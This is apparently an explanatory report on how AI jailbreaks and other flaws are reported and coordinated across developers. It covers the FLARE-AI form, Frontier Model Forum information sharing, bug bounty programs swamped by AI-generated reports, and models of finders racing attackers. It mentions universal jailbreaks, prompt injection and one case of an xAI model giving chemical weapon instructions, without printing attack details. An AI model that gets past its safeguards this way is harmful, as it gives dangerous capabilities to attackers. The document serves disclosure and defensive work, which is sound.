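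A flaw can affect several companies in two ways. Their products may use the same model, in which case a repair by the model's developer may protect all of them. Or separately trained models may share a weakness, and then each developer has to deal with its own. A finder often can't tell which is the case, because companies don't always say which model a product contains. The finder also can't assume that a flaw in one model exists in another. Research involving one of the two writers of the AI Frontiers proposal for a clearinghouse found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Testing every assistant would show which ones have the flaw, but could break every company's terms of service.

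Reporting a flaw to every developer also takes time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more. At the $50 an hour used earlier, an eight-hour day costs the finder $400. Most public programs don't pay for jailbreaks, so a finder who cares only about money would stop after reporting to the one or two developers that pay.

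The first developer to receive the report could warn the others much more easily, but it would have to admit a weakness to its competitors and help them fix theirs. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Developers may also worry about lawsuits, since a written record of a known jailbreak could help someone prove negligence.

### Twelve reporting systems

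The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared belong to developers, security organizations and public databases of AI failures. Only three accept anonymous reports, but nine provide a route to public disclosure and eight have a process for coordinating with other organizations. These are seven of the 12:

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordination with others |
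|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI program | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |

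The last column probably overstates how cooperative developers are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all get a "yes" because they have a process for sharing reports with someone, but that could be a supplier or a government rather than a competitor.

A finder could complete the security forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by filling in as few as 17 required fields. It probably takes longer to find the right forms, work out whether each company accepts reports of the flaw, and describe it again under different headings.

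Longpre and colleagues group the difficulties into five design problems. Channels are hard to find and their operators explain little about what happens to a report. Scopes are unclear, and each organization classifies harms in its own way. Many forms don't ask for details that reviewers need. The first recipient of a report rarely passes it on. Finders get little guidance about material that is illegal to possess.

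Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues don't say how many. People willing to discuss flaw reporting are presumably better informed about it than most, and if so, ordinary users are even less likely to know about the channels.

Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities. A developer with a week before publication should work differently from one with three months. Others could easily add the question.

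Anonymity is harder to provide than the table suggests. If an anonymous report on a hosted model includes the exact prompt and time of the test, the developer can look for the matching account in its logs. Leaving out those details makes the report harder to reproduce. Sending the report through a coordinator helps only if the coordinator removes those details before passing it on. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers let anonymous finders keep answering questions while staff reproduce and fix the flaw, which a plain email address doesn't allow.

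### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that Longpre and colleagues built so that a finder could write one report for many recipients. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the third ends the normal submission and shows guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, so a finder whose flaw has no malicious use doesn't see questions about attackers.

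The form has up to 30 fields. The six required ones cover who is reporting, which system has the flaw, what kind of flaw it is, what happened, what harm it could do and when. The paper is inconsistent about whether finders must identify themselves, since one appendix lists an identifier for the finder as required and another makes contact details optional. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs. Once the finder selects a system, the site displays the developer's policies, which makes it easier to say which rule the system broke.

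The site then produces the report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that a recipient's software can sort reports by model or severity without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the formats of CERT/CC and several databases. The site suggests recipients: the developer of any model the finder names, CERT/CC for a security flaw, and incident databases for a flaw that has already caused harm. The finder chooses who receives the report, or downloads it and sends it personally.

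By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on a central server. This protects finders and leaves no central collection of reports to steal, but the site's operators can't notice when two people report the same flaw, or check a month later whether developers have fixed it. Longpre and colleagues describe interfaces through which recipients could retrieve old reports in bulk and send status updates, but somebody would have to store the reports for these to work.

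FLARE-AI also relies on the finder to know which systems have the flaw. The sample report in the paper names only an OpenAI model, so OpenAI is the only developer the site would suggest, even if the same technique worked on other companies' models. Some researchers the team consulted were unsure whether to select every affected model individually. FLARE-AI therefore removes most of the work of sending a report to known recipients, but much less of the work of identifying them.

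CERT/CC could help a report reach other developers, since FLARE-AI connects to its case-handling platform, VINCE. A finder who has tested only one model could send the report there and leave the search for other affected developers to people with better contacts.

### Testing and adoption

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people at AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports of real flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model and a description box for each uploaded file.

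These trials are good evidence of where the form confused people. But the participants already had a flaw and had agreed to report it, so the trials are poor evidence of whether the form will increase reporting. They could not show whether a shorter process would persuade someone who would otherwise have posted the flaw online or ignored it. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

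FLARE-AI opened to the public on July 1, 2026, as a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the others, the site produced a list of recipients and a file for the finder to send. A month later, AI Frontiers still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. There appears to be no public count of reports sent through it, or later evidence of wide adoption.

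OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design, which makes their eventual participation more likely. But agreeing to receive reports is a much smaller commitment than acting on them. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers proposal, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company specifies for problems with its models. He included partly redacted evidence that an xAI model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

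Finders may also hesitate to use a shared form if it costs them a bounty. A developer could decide that a report sent outside its bounty program doesn't qualify for payment, and 0DIN doesn't buy faults that someone has already reported. A finder who hopes to be paid would have to claim the reward before notifying everyone else. Developers could prevent this delay by treating the time on a FLARE-AI report as the time of submission to their own programs.

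### Who judges a flaw that several developers share?

Developers who receive the same report may disagree about whether it describes a flaw. A model sold as a finished assistant should probably refuse some requests that a base model, which other companies will adapt, can reasonably answer. To handle such disagreements, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope, and asks each developer to write down both in an extended model card, a public document describing the model.

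In one of their examples, the maker of a malware detector promises a false positive rate of 0.001, meaning that the detector wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000. Suppose a finder submits 1,000 harmless files and the detector flags five. If the promise were true and the files were a fair sample, the chance of five or more false alarms would be

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{e^{-1}\,1^k}{k!} \approx 0.4\%$$

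That looks like strong evidence of a flaw, but it would not be if the finder had tested 100,000 files and submitted a selection that included the five worst results. Under the proposal, the developer can therefore reject a report on statistical grounds, and the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without showing them to the finder.

Cattell and colleagues also want software to check submitted examples automatically and recheck them periodically, in case a later version of the model brings the flaw back. For general-purpose models, they would add a use to the card once enough people had adopted it, even if the developer never intended it. Otherwise, a developer could avoid most reports by promising very little.

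The organizers of a public testing event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference tried much of this. Participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues consider the event proof that the process is feasible. The process was probably easier to run there than it would be for a commercial product, whose developer has more to lose from an unfavorable ruling and no obligation to accept it.

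*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a wider system with three parts. Finders would use standard flaw reports and follow common rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programs that cover a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbor. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone it concerned, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. FLARE-AI supplies a version of the standard report and handles part of the distribution, but it can't decide when to publish, which is the center's other main job.

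That decision gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each has an 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 finish in time is

$$0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$$

On average, two or three developers would still be vulnerable on day 90. Publishing then would expose the users of any late companies, but waiting for the slowest developer would let one company delay publication for everyone. Under the 2025 proposal, the center would set the period for sensitive flaws and consider requests to extend it. Finders now decide for themselves when to publish, as the finders of the Whisper Leak flaw did with 28 providers.

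According to Stanford HAI, the team behind the proposal was discussing a pilot of the center with partners. The US government could also do part of the center's work. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* describes a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for flaw reports and keep a central database.

### Do developers tell one another?

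The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs the main arrangement for sharing between developers. Its executive director lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, but the agreement focuses narrowly on risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

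The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members have used its information-sharing channel to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum gives no numbers, so members could have shared thousands of jailbreaks or a few dozen. AI Frontiers asks for figures on how much members use the channel. The Forum could publish these without revealing any jailbreak.

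A finder's report can enter this exchange if the developer that receives it decides to share it. The Forum has helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's announcement and progress update don't mention reports from outside finders, so someone who reports a universal jailbreak to OpenAI can't be sure that Google will hear about it.

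Many affected companies are also outside the Forum. Of the four companies that had mitigated Whisper Leak by October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft are members but xAI and Mistral are not. The Forum plans to try sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a broader draft plan from August 2026 by an alliance of more than 120 organizations. The plan covers confidential reporting of AI security incidents and near misses, and prompt notice to anyone affected.

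Finders could alert some of the other affected developers themselves if their agreements allowed it. For ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organization. Its unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, opened in 2026, requires no nondisclosure agreement and lets finders report the same jailbreak to other vendors. The biology programs at Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, are more restrictive, and AI Frontiers considers it unclear whether their nondisclosure agreements let finders tell other developers.

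Even if biological jailbreaks should stay within a small group, a developer that forbids a finder from warning other companies should warn them itself. It could promise to send any confirmed universal jailbreak to the Forum within a few days and to tell the finder once it has.

Developers also need to agree on how serious a jailbreak is, or one may ignore a warning that another considers urgent. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in 2026, and in November the Forum proposed a more general one. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum's scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's capabilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Each developer would still have to work out its own score, because the same jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model, but they would all be using the same criteria.

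### Leaks and incomplete reports

If each organization that knows about a flaw has a 1% risk of leaking it, as assumed earlier, and the finder has the same risk, telling 12 developers gives about a 12% chance of a leak before the fix, compared with 2% for telling one. The added risk may still be worth accepting. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of discovering the flaw independently within a year. If only one developer is told and fixes it, the other 11 systems stay open, and attackers can break into 5.5 of them on average. If all 12 are told and fix it promptly, the main danger is a leak before anyone has finished. That would expose all 12 systems, but at a 12% chance the average is about 1.5. Even if half the developers never fixed the flaw, the average would be about 4.1.

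The comparison would change if some recipients were careless or dishonest. If each organization had a 10% risk of leaking the report, a leak would be more likely than not. A coordinator should therefore check who is asking to receive reports, and could give a company with poor security only a short warning until it was ready to act. Longpre and colleagues similarly propose giving developers the full technical details and giving incident databases only what is safe to publish.

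Many flaws don't need this much secrecy. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers the organization's own evaluations of AI systems, provides for giving developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. It puts most problems with model behavior in a separate category. Someone who discovers that several assistants give biased career advice can probably tell all the developers and the public at once, since attackers would gain little from knowing.

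Short forms can also lead to more follow-up questions. A finder can complete FLARE-AI's required fields without explaining how to reproduce the flaw, though the 2025 proposal made that explanation part of every report. If 12 developers each ask questions that take 15 minutes to answer, the finder spends three hours answering them, which could easily exceed the time saved on the form. An anonymous finder who leaves no contact details can't answer at all. It would make sense to keep the six-field version for people who stumble on a flaw, but require steps for reproducing it before the site sends a report to more than two or three developers.

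A mistaken report also wastes more time when it goes to everyone. If 12 developers each spend two hours finding out that a flaw isn't real, they lose 24 hours in total. A coordinator that checked the report first would lose only two, but valid reports would have to wait in its queue.

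## What happens when AI tools flood the channels with reports?

A language model can write a convincing vulnerability report in seconds, even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. Bugcrowd argues in *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* that convincing reports now take much less effort to produce than to check. In 2025 the main complaint was false reports. By the spring of 2026, some programs were also receiving more reports of real faults than they could handle. Almost all the evidence comes from ordinary software.

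Most reports were already invalid before these tools spread. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that Sophos, a security company, has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions (19%) its own program has received since December 2017. In Google's first year of AI reports, about one in six led to a mitigation. At these rates, a program reviews five or six reports for each useful one, so its staff have little spare time when submissions double. Sophos' engineers recently spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vivid report that turned out to be completely fabricated.

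### curl before and after its bounty

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool that transfers data over the internet. At one point its maintainers received seven AI-generated submissions in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had been thinking for months about dropping rewards. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he worried that this would drive away some highly skilled finders, and doubted that it would stop the flood, because many people sending false reports seemed to believe they were helping.

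curl announced the end of its bounty in January 2026 and closed it on February 1. Reports then became better but also more numerous. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that false AI reports were no longer a problem. About 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many others described ordinary bugs. Nearly all showed signs of AI use. But they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying in May that curl was receiving more than one a day. At that rate, the maintainers would have to fix about one new vulnerability a week.

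Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the drop in bad reports than curl's decision to stop paying bounties. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. The curl case is stronger evidence that people kept sending reports, including good ones, after the payments ended.

curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports altogether for July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes the maintainers' relief and says that only one report arrived by email during the break. He expected a backlog when the form reopened on August 3. Instead, curl received seven reports that week, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

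If people had found faults in July at May's rate and saved them, more than 30 reports would have been waiting. Finders may have given up, lost interest or not looked during the break, or there may have been fewer easy faults left. Stenberg says other security teams he belongs to saw no real slowdown. He doesn't know yet whether attackers took advantage of the pause, so it is too early to call the pause harmless.

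### How platforms and other programs responded

Bugcrowd announced on March 10, 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It blamed automated systems that submit reports in bulk, inexperienced finders using AI agents, and security firms that were using its triage decisions to train their own AI. These firms sent vague reports from several accounts to learn which reports Bugcrowd would accept.

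Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes the same episode as a more than fourfold rise in submissions, but a queue can grow much faster than submissions. Suppose a platform receives and clears 100 reports a day and has 125 waiting. If submissions rise by 20% and staff still clear 100 a day, the queue will grow by 420 reports in three weeks, or 336%. Bugcrowd's figure is good evidence that triage was falling behind, but it doesn't show how much submissions rose.

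Bugcrowd began permanently banning accounts that submit low-effort reports in bulk. It reviews accounts after ten consecutive invalid reports and may suspend them for 30 days if the cause is unchecked AI output. It later announced that from May everyone would have to verify their identity before submitting to its managed bounty programs. Finders can still report under vulnerability disclosure policies on the platform without doing so. Bugcrowd also limits how many reports accounts with poor records can have under review at once.

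In May 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* told finders to include a working demonstration of real harm, and replaced cash with merchandise for minor findings that lead to a fix. In July, GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) introduced a permanent invitation-only program and set a fixed payment for each severity level. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that payments in the public program fell by at least half at every level.

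| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

This rewards good work, but it gives newcomers a reason to delay reporting faults. A newcomer with three high-severity faults would earn $15,000 by reporting them all at once. If she reported two, waited for an invitation and then reported the third, she would earn $30,000. GitHub could prevent this by paying the higher rate for any further faults a finder reports while waiting for admission.

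GitHub also began using HackerOne's *signal*, a score that reflects a finder's record of valid reports. People below the required score get up to four initial submissions. Oyama and colleagues report in their survey of these rules that the Node.js project was stricter and blocked new finders with no signal from submitting. They also describe measures at several platforms that mostly serve cryptocurrency projects. Immunefi limits new finders to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Cantina takes a deposit with each report, keeps it if the report is spam, and refunds it if the finder made an honest mistake. Since July 2023, before the flood began, Sherlock has withheld payments from finders with too few valid reports.

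In June, Apple limited how many reports each finder can have open. The limit is secret, and finders who reach it reportedly have to wait 30 days, according to Ticong (2026) in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for faults in open-source software, paused new submissions (SecurityWeek, 2026). Intel also suspended its bounty but hasn't confirmed that AI reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

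In March 2026, Google began requiring better evidence for reports to its open-source program, though the rule seems to have applied only to some categories of software. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) claimed that the program would no longer accept AI-generated reports, but the statement it quotes contains only the evidence requirement. The rule evidently wasn't enough. In October, Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in the program because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

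### What changed for AI faults

Of these programs, GitHub's changed most clearly for AI faults. GitHub now considers a prompt injection the user's responsibility if it comes from content the user chose to give an AI tool, such as a repository they asked it to analyze. A finder could therefore fully demonstrate such an injection and still earn nothing. GitHub's reasoning works for a file that somebody deliberately opened, but much less well for an agent that chooses what to read as it works. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass a security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content.

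OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty two weeks after Bugcrowd's announcement. The program's 50% threshold for prompt injections would help keep out unchecked reports, but OpenAI may have set it for other reasons, since its announcement doesn't mention AI-generated submissions. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd for its public bounties, so its finders probably have to pass the new identity checks too. OpenAI's form already ruled out anonymous reporting, and these checks would make it even harder to introduce.

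### A race between finders and attackers

Stricter rules save time on triage, but may discourage people who would have found serious faults. Oyama and colleagues examine this tradeoff by extending a 2024 model by Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang.

In the original model, a developer first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor faults. Expert finders and attackers then decide how hard to search for severe faults, while less skilled finders look only for minor ones. Whoever reaches a fault first gets the benefit. The developer pays a bounty and fixes the fault if a finder is first, but suffers a breach before fixing it if an attacker is.

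Suppose there are $n$ experts who each put in effort $\alpha$, and $m$ attackers who each put in effort $\mu$. The chance that a particular expert reaches a given severe fault first is

$$P = \frac{(s-1)\,\alpha}{s\,[(n-1)\alpha + m\mu]}, \qquad s=n+m$$

The expression in square brackets is the total effort of the expert's rivals, so the expert's chance rises with their own effort and falls as others search harder. Searching also costs more as effort increases. Gal-Or and colleagues found that a larger bounty for severe faults makes finders win more often and attackers less often, and that a developer does better with a well-priced program than with none.

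Their model assumed that joining a program and reviewing reports cost nothing. Oyama and colleagues added an *entry cost* for experts, which could be a deposit or the time needed to build a demonstration. Experts join until the expected gain from searching just covers this cost. Attackers don't submit reports, so it doesn't apply to them. Oyama and colleagues also added a triage cost for the developer, equal to the experts' total search effort multiplied by $\beta$, which represents the burden of reviewing their reports.

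### Working through the example

The main example has ten attackers, a breach that costs the developer 30 units, and a bounty of 20.46. Stricter rules raise the entry cost by 36%, from 0.1285 to 0.1750. The table shows the effects on the developer's costs before triage. Some entries combine the published figures.

| | Looser rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert finders | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per finder | 0.36 | 0.42 |
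| Total effort by finders | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Each finder's chance of being first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Expected damage from attacks | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| Total cost before triage | 13.10 | 14.28 |

The developer saves 2.38 units in bounties but expects 3.56 more in damage, so it loses about 1.18 before triage. It also has fewer reports to review. Stricter rules break even when that saving equals the loss:

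$$\beta^* = \frac{14.28-13.10}{9.25-3.68} \approx 0.21$$

The developer loses below this level and gains above it. At a triage burden of 0.40, for example, it gains about 1.05 units.

Each remaining finder does better under the stricter rules, partly because there are fewer rivals and partly because experts stay only if their expected gain covers the higher entry cost. Those who stay search about 17% harder, but two-thirds of the pool leaves, so total effort falls by 60% and attackers win more of the races. A platform that looked only at average earnings or success rates would wrongly think its rules were working well.

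The figures of 25.8 finders and a triage burden of 0.21 come from a model, and nobody has measured either at a real company. Oyama and colleagues chose inputs similar to those in the earlier model's examples, then tried 13 variations. There was always a break-even point, but it ranged from 0.12 to 1.92, mostly because the cost of a breach varied. In five of the 14 cases, stricter rules drove out every expert, so those cases effectively compared having a program with having none. When they reduced the attackers' gains to make attackers win less often, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20.

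The result also depends on the developer leaving its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a developer that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from stricter rules, because it could reduce the number of reports at lower cost by paying less. If the triage burden is 0.20, it raises its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67 in response to the rules, but it still loses more than half its experts, and its total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99. Real developers may find it even harder to win experts back by paying more, because supply on HackerOne responds only weakly to bounty size.

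A developer can't look up its own $\beta$, but Oyama and colleagues offer a test that uses the developer's records. At worst, attackers exploit every fault that finders no longer report. The rules have therefore helped if the developer's savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a developer saves $200,000 a year and a breach would cost $50,000. The rules have certainly helped if valid severe reports fall by fewer than four a year. If they fall by ten, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not have found those faults.

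### Do finders and attackers look for the same faults?

The model overestimates the harm from stricter rules if attackers and finders mostly look for different faults. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study in which the chance that someone else had found the same vulnerability was below 1% after 90 days but about 40% after 14 years. So if stricter rules discourage finders from reporting faults, attackers might still not discover most of those faults within a few months.

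Stenberg says that curl now easily gets very detailed duplicate reports, apparently because different people's AI tools lead them to the same faults, and that attackers can use those tools too. If attackers and finders increasingly run similar searches, the older figures will understate how often attackers exploit a fault whose report was lost. Nobody seems to have measured how often the two groups find the same AI faults, such as jailbreaks.

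Attackers may sometimes report faults to the program themselves. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 to a pseudonymous finder for a fault that attackers had already been exploiting, and it couldn't establish whether the finder had any connection to the attacks. Requiring reporters to pass an identity check or pay a deposit might therefore occasionally affect attackers too.

More importantly, the model has no worthless reports. All of its severe-fault reports come from experts who are really searching, though the rules exist mainly to keep out people who aren't. The model therefore includes the main harm from stricter rules but not their main benefit.

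In a rough calculation with a triage burden of 0.10, the developer loses 1.18 units under stricter rules before triage is counted and saves 0.56 on reviewing experts' reports, for a net loss of 0.62. The developer would gain if the rules also saved more than 0.62 on reviewing worthless reports. That is about two-thirds of the original review burden from experts' reports, and a program where most submissions are invalid could easily save that much.

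### Duplicates and unchecked reports

Even when reports are true, each additional one is worth less. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a rise in duplicate reports on a bounty platform reduced the expected reward for valid work, according to a study by Aviram Zrahia, Neil Gandal, Sarit Markovich and Michael Riordan, cited by Oyama and colleagues.

A simple calculation shows why duplicates can grow so quickly. If a product has 100 faults and each report is equally likely to describe any of them, the expected number of different faults in $N$ reports is

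$$100\,(1-0.99^N)$$

With 50 reports, the developer learns of about 40 faults and gets about 10 duplicates. With 100 reports, it learns of about 63 faults and gets about 37 duplicates, more than three times as many. The study's data end in 2021, before AI tools were widespread. If those tools keep leading people to the same faults, duplicates should rise even faster than in this example, where finders search independently.

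Requiring proof doesn't filter out duplicate reports, since a duplicate can include a valid demonstration. Developers can reduce duplicates by fixing faults faster or by publishing a list of known problems that aren't dangerous to reveal.

Unchecked reports have a different cause. Finders save time by not checking their reports, and the developer has to check them instead. In 2016, Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags modeled ways to make finders check their own reports, including rewarding them for it. Their model does not include a race with attackers, but it deals directly with invalid reports.

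In a hypothetical case, suppose an AI tool suggests a fault that has a 10% chance of being real, and a valid report pays $1,000. The finder could spend $50 worth of time checking the fault and discard it if it is false. They would expect to earn $50 this way, compared with $100 if they submitted it unchecked. Reviewing a false report costs the developer $100, so a check would save the developer $90 on average, but the finder has no financial reason to do one.

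The developer could take a deposit and keep it if the report is invalid. Any deposit above about $56 would make checking worthwhile for the finder. The developer could instead pay a bonus on valid reports to people who rarely submit invalid ones. That bonus would have to exceed $500, because the finder gets it only one time in ten. OpenAI's 15% bonus for high-quality reports would come to only $150 here. Deposits are much cheaper for the developer, but they transfer the risk to finders, who may not trust the developer to decide fairly.

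### Whom does each rule keep out?

The rules differ in which honest finders they discourage:

| Rule | Unwanted reports it reduces | Honest finders it may discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Unchecked reports in large numbers | People with little money or no convenient way to pay |
| Proof requirement | Plausible descriptions of faults that don't exist | People who can't demonstrate the fault safely or lack the skill |
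| Limit on submissions | Bulk submissions from one account | Experts with many real faults to report |
| Reputation requirement | Submissions from new or disposable accounts | Newcomers |
| Identity check | Use of several accounts by one person | People who fear legal trouble or need anonymity |
| Automated filter | Reports with recognizable defects | Anyone whose valid report the filter rejects |

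Reputation requirements seem particularly unsuitable for jailbreaks, because people without any record often find them by accident. They would also have kept out the few newcomers who did so well in Google's program after it raised rewards. GitHub's allowance of four initial submissions is much better than Node.js's ban, since someone who stumbles on one fault needs to send only one report. Limits on open reports hardly harm accidental finders, but they could delay an expert who finds ten real faults in a week.

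Oyama and colleagues favor filters that remove worthless reports directly, provided they rarely reject good ones. Suppose 19% of 1,000 reports are valid, as was the case at Sophos, and a filter rejects 90% of the invalid reports but also 5% of the valid ones. Staff would review about 262 reports instead of 1,000, and 69% of them would be valid. They would miss nine or ten real faults unless the people who reported them could appeal. A filter this accurate may not exist yet, especially since polished writing no longer indicates careful work.

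For ordinary software, Sophos recommends automatically running each demonstration on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. Google now asks for concise reports that contain little more than a *reproducer*, something that triggers the fault, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). Both approaches test the fault itself, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the report.

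### Proving a jailbreak that works only some of the time

A jailbreak that works 10% of the time would usually fail a single automatic test, and the developer might wrongly treat the report as spam. The developer should repeat the test, which takes little effort once it is automatic. Twenty-nine independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

An invented jailbreak would normally never work, so even one real success is good evidence that the finder didn't make it up. A developer could run a reported jailbreak several times to decide whether a person should review it, and consider the success rate later, when setting the reward.

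If the automatic test uses another model to grade the answers, and that model wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful, there is about a 25% chance of at least one false success in 29 attempts. A person should therefore read the answers marked as harmful, which would usually be only a few. The developer should also run the same request without the jailbreak. If the tested model gives the forbidden answer just as often, the finder may have found a real flaw, but the jailbreak isn't the cause.

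Developers of hosted models can also use their logs to catch fabricated transcripts. If a finder submits the identifier of the conversation where the jailbreak worked, the developer can automatically compare the logged conversation with the report. The finder wouldn't need a deposit, a reputation or much technical skill. This check wouldn't help with anonymous reports or with models people run on their own computers.
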